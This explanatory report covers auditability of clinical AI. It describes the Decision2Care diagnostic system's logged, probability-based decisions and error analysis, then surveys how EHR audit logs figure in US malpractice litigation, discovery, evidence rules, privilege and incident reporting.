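Decision2Care, a system Bao and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids part of this problem because it makes decisions from probabilities rather than by writing text. At each step, a model gives probabilities for a fixed set of options, such as possible diagnoses, and separate software applies fixed rules to those probabilities. For example, the software orders a test if the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5.

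The log stores each question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule. A reviewer can ask a saved question again, or remove a test result and repeat the whole diagnosis. Repeating the diagnosis took a median of 2.2 seconds. Removing the results for two pancreatic enzymes lowered accuracy in patients with pancreatitis by 54 percentage points. This shows that the diagnoses depended on those results, without relying on a model's explanation afterwards.

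On 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, Decision2Care was right 86.5% of the time. Agents based on three language models scored from 86.1% to 91.7%, so Decision2Care was more auditable but not the most accurate. Its accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 87.0% over five runs, so it does not give identical answers every time.

Decision2Care was highly confident in 269 diagnoses, and four of them were wrong. In each of the four cases, its confidence jumped when it received a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system made that its diagnosis. Removing the report corrected the other three diagnoses but not this one. The system had also failed to order the enzyme test for pancreatitis, and adding the result lowered its confidence enough to send the case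 to a clinician.

An investigator would find such leads useful, but the test was retrospective, and the researchers already knew the right diagnoses when they traced the errors. All four errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and the detailed audit did not cover the 67 wrong diagnoses in which the system was less confident. Nobody has yet measured whether the log helps a hospital investigate a real incident faster or more accurately. Bao and colleagues call for prospective studies of how clinicians use the log and what a review costs.

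The design also needs a fixed list of options, so a follow-up service could use it to decide whether a call is an emergency, but not to write the summary for Dr B. Two alternative models ran on a single small computer, so a hospital could keep its own copy and decide when to change versions.

### How audit logs have changed malpractice cases

American courts have years of experience with EHR audit logs, which lawyers usually call audit trails. Sittig and Wright (2023) note that people also use these logs to find out whether automated decision support contributed to an incident.

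An audit log can help defend a clinician. *Caution*, an article on printed records, describes a doctor whose patient left against medical advice. The doctor's entry about the departure was missing from the first printout of the chart but appeared in a later one, so the doctor seemed to have fabricated it. The audit log showed that the doctor made the entry before a nurse recorded the patient's departure. The defence team also had to persuade a representative of the EHR vendor to testify about how the system worked. The case was dismissed.

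In a case described by Davenport (2026), the log showed that a physician had written and signed the whole visit note while the patient was still having vital signs checked. *Suspicious Changes to ED Chart Become Central Focus of Malpractice Lawsuit* reports two cases in which logs showed that staff had added or changed notes after an emergency visit. An expert quoted in the article calls such cases "virtually indefensible".

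Missing entries can become evidence too. In *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases*, claimants' lawyers describe a medical practice that said it had one version of a chart and eventually produced three. The log at first lacked some entries, and the practice later supplied them. They showed that its chief operating officer had accessed the record while the physician was editing it.

### Whether fuller logs protect clinicians

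Clinicians who fear detailed logs have good reasons. The logs timestamp every delay, and a jury that knows the patient had a clot may find it hard to imagine how the case looked at 18:52. A lawyer could also present a ten-second view of a card as carelessness, even if the surgeon understood it at once.

The counterargument is that clinicians may be judged by guesswork when a log has too little detail. *Practice Tips*, published by the malpractice insurer Medical Mutual, says that a record of a timely review and response can support a physician's defence, while a record of opening an abnormal result and doing nothing can support a claim of negligence. A log containing only "sent to Dr A, 18:52" and "not opened" would make Dr A look responsible for the whole delay. But the rota records show that Dr A's shift ended eight minutes later and that the software then kept waiting.

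Fuller logs therefore tend to help clinicians who acted reasonably, provided that the logs also cover the software and the working conditions.

### Disputes over access to logs

Patients can often obtain audit logs through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In *Gilbert v Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered the hospital to produce a log that the claimant wanted in order to measure how involved the senior emergency physician had been. *Audit Trail, I.E., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff's Medical Records* (Freeman, 2019) reports that a New York appeals court also allowed discovery of a log in a dispute about care after foot surgery.

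A right to see the log leaves open what the log must contain. The Illinois Appellate Court's *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (2025) describes a dispute over a birth in 2014. In January 2019, the family asked for a history of changes to the records. The hospital supplied logs of who had opened the records and said its software could not log word-for-word changes. At an inspection of the live system, another tool listed when people had modified the record, but not what they had changed.

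In January 2022 the trial judge penalized the hospital by entering judgment against it on liability. *Sanctions against health system demonstrate that it's time to get serious* (2022) points out that this came before anyone had given depositions about the medicine. The judgment became a widely cited warning, but in 2023 the state's supreme court had it withdrawn and replaced with a nominal contempt finding so that the hospital could appeal. In May 2025 the appellate court cancelled that finding too, because the medical records the hospital had produced already included every version of each edited note. The appellate order is not a binding precedent. The case went back to the trial court more than six years after the family's request.

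Courts can still order a close inspection of the system. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an Illinois appeals court found it reasonable to let a patient's technical consultant oversee an unfiltered extraction of audit data from a hospital's live system.

Access is more complicated when a vendor holds the log. In *Peck v Chung* (New York County Supreme Court, 2026), a doctor used EHR software under a licence that gave the vendor ownership of the files its programs produced. The doctor tried to get the audit data directly from the vendor and failed. The vendor later supplied three files to the doctor's lawyers, but a paralegal couldn't open one of them and converted all three to PDF. The patient's side received 192 pages of unreadable characters and logs with missing times.

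The patient's expert alleged deliberate manipulation, and the lawyers denied altering anything except the format. The court did not find that anyone had tampered with the data. It ordered the lawyers to hand over the original files and subpoenaed the vendor, with the patient's side paying the vendor's costs. It could not let the expert inspect the vendor's computers, because the vendor was not a party and nobody had served it with the request.

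A hospital can avoid much of this by writing access to the logs into its contract with the vendor. The contract should require the vendor to deliver complete logs in their original format within a few days of an incident, along with a guide to the fields, and to provide someone who can explain the logs under oath. The hospital should keep an untouched copy and calculate its hash immediately.

### Getting machine records into evidence

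In a US federal court, a party that offers a log as evidence must first show that the log is what the party says it is. A witness can explain how the system works and show that it produces accurate results, or a qualified person can certify this in writing under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 902(14) allows similar certification of a copied file, typically by showing that its hash matches the original's. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence, and these are often modelled on the federal ones.

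The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove that they are true. It generally doesn't cover an automatic entry such as a delivery receipt, because no person made the statement. Dr B's dictated note is a person's statement, but it can usually be admitted as a business record if Dr B made it promptly as part of normal work. The other side can still argue that an admitted record is wrong, for example because the system's clock was slow.

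The requirements for expert testimony do not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's opinion without an expert, as Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A human expert would have to show that the same opinion rested on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example that rule-makers used, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician missed a diagnosis.

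A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap, but after a public consultation, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. The redrafted version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

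Progress since then has been slow. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that speakers at expert panels on 15 October had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules.

In the knee patient's case, it would matter what the evidence was offered to prove. A lawyer could offer the card's "possible clot in the lung" to show what Dr B read at 19:11, whether or not the card was accurate. A lawyer who offered an AI system's later opinion that a call at 19:04 would have prevented the harm should need an expert, with or without Rule 707.

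### What stays confidential in an internal review

Hospitals investigate more candidly when staff know their discussion won't appear in court. Many US states protect peer review, in which clinicians judge colleagues' work. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects analysis that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and studies incidents in confidence.

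These protections generally cover the analysis and not the original records. Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics reports a case in which a child died after brain surgery and the parent received two charts that allegedly differed. The hospital argued that peer review privilege protected the audit logs, but a federal court in Illinois disagreed. Attaching a log to a confidential review is therefore unlikely to hide the log, and may start a dispute over the whole file.

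A hospital should keep the logs and the factual timeline apart from its opinions about who could have done better. It can then give the family the facts without handing over the staff's private discussion. Lawyers should approve the arrangement in advance, because the rules vary between states and a hospital can lose legal protection for the discussion by using it for other purposes.

### Where to report, and what reports leave out

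No single body collects all clinical AI incidents in the US or England.

| Channel | What it receives | Limit for a failed handoff |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. | Software that only makes follow-up calls may not count as a device. |
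| Patient safety organisations | US hospitals can voluntarily share incidents and near misses in confidence. | Patients and other hospitals rarely see individual reports. |
| The Joint Commission | Accredited hospitals can report events that caused death or severe harm, and must analyse them. | A late handoff that did little harm would not qualify. |
| NHS England and the UK device regulator | Staff record safety events in a national NHS service, and report device problems through the Yellow Card scheme. | The hospital may have to report the same incident twice. |

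Providers of high-risk AI in the EU will have separate reporting duties once the AI Act's rules apply to them.

Incident reports often contain too little information to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25.2%) might involve a problem with the AI and that another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. Incidents that nobody recognises are never reported, so the number of reports can't show how often AI systems cause harm.

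A report on the knee patient should therefore include the software and rule versions, the trigger, the single rota lookup, the times of delivery and acceptance, and the text that the pause failed to cancel. It should also state that the AI recognised the emergency correctly. If the report gives only "AI follow-up system, delayed response", another hospital might test its model's medical accuracy and never check what happens to an open handoff when the shift changes.
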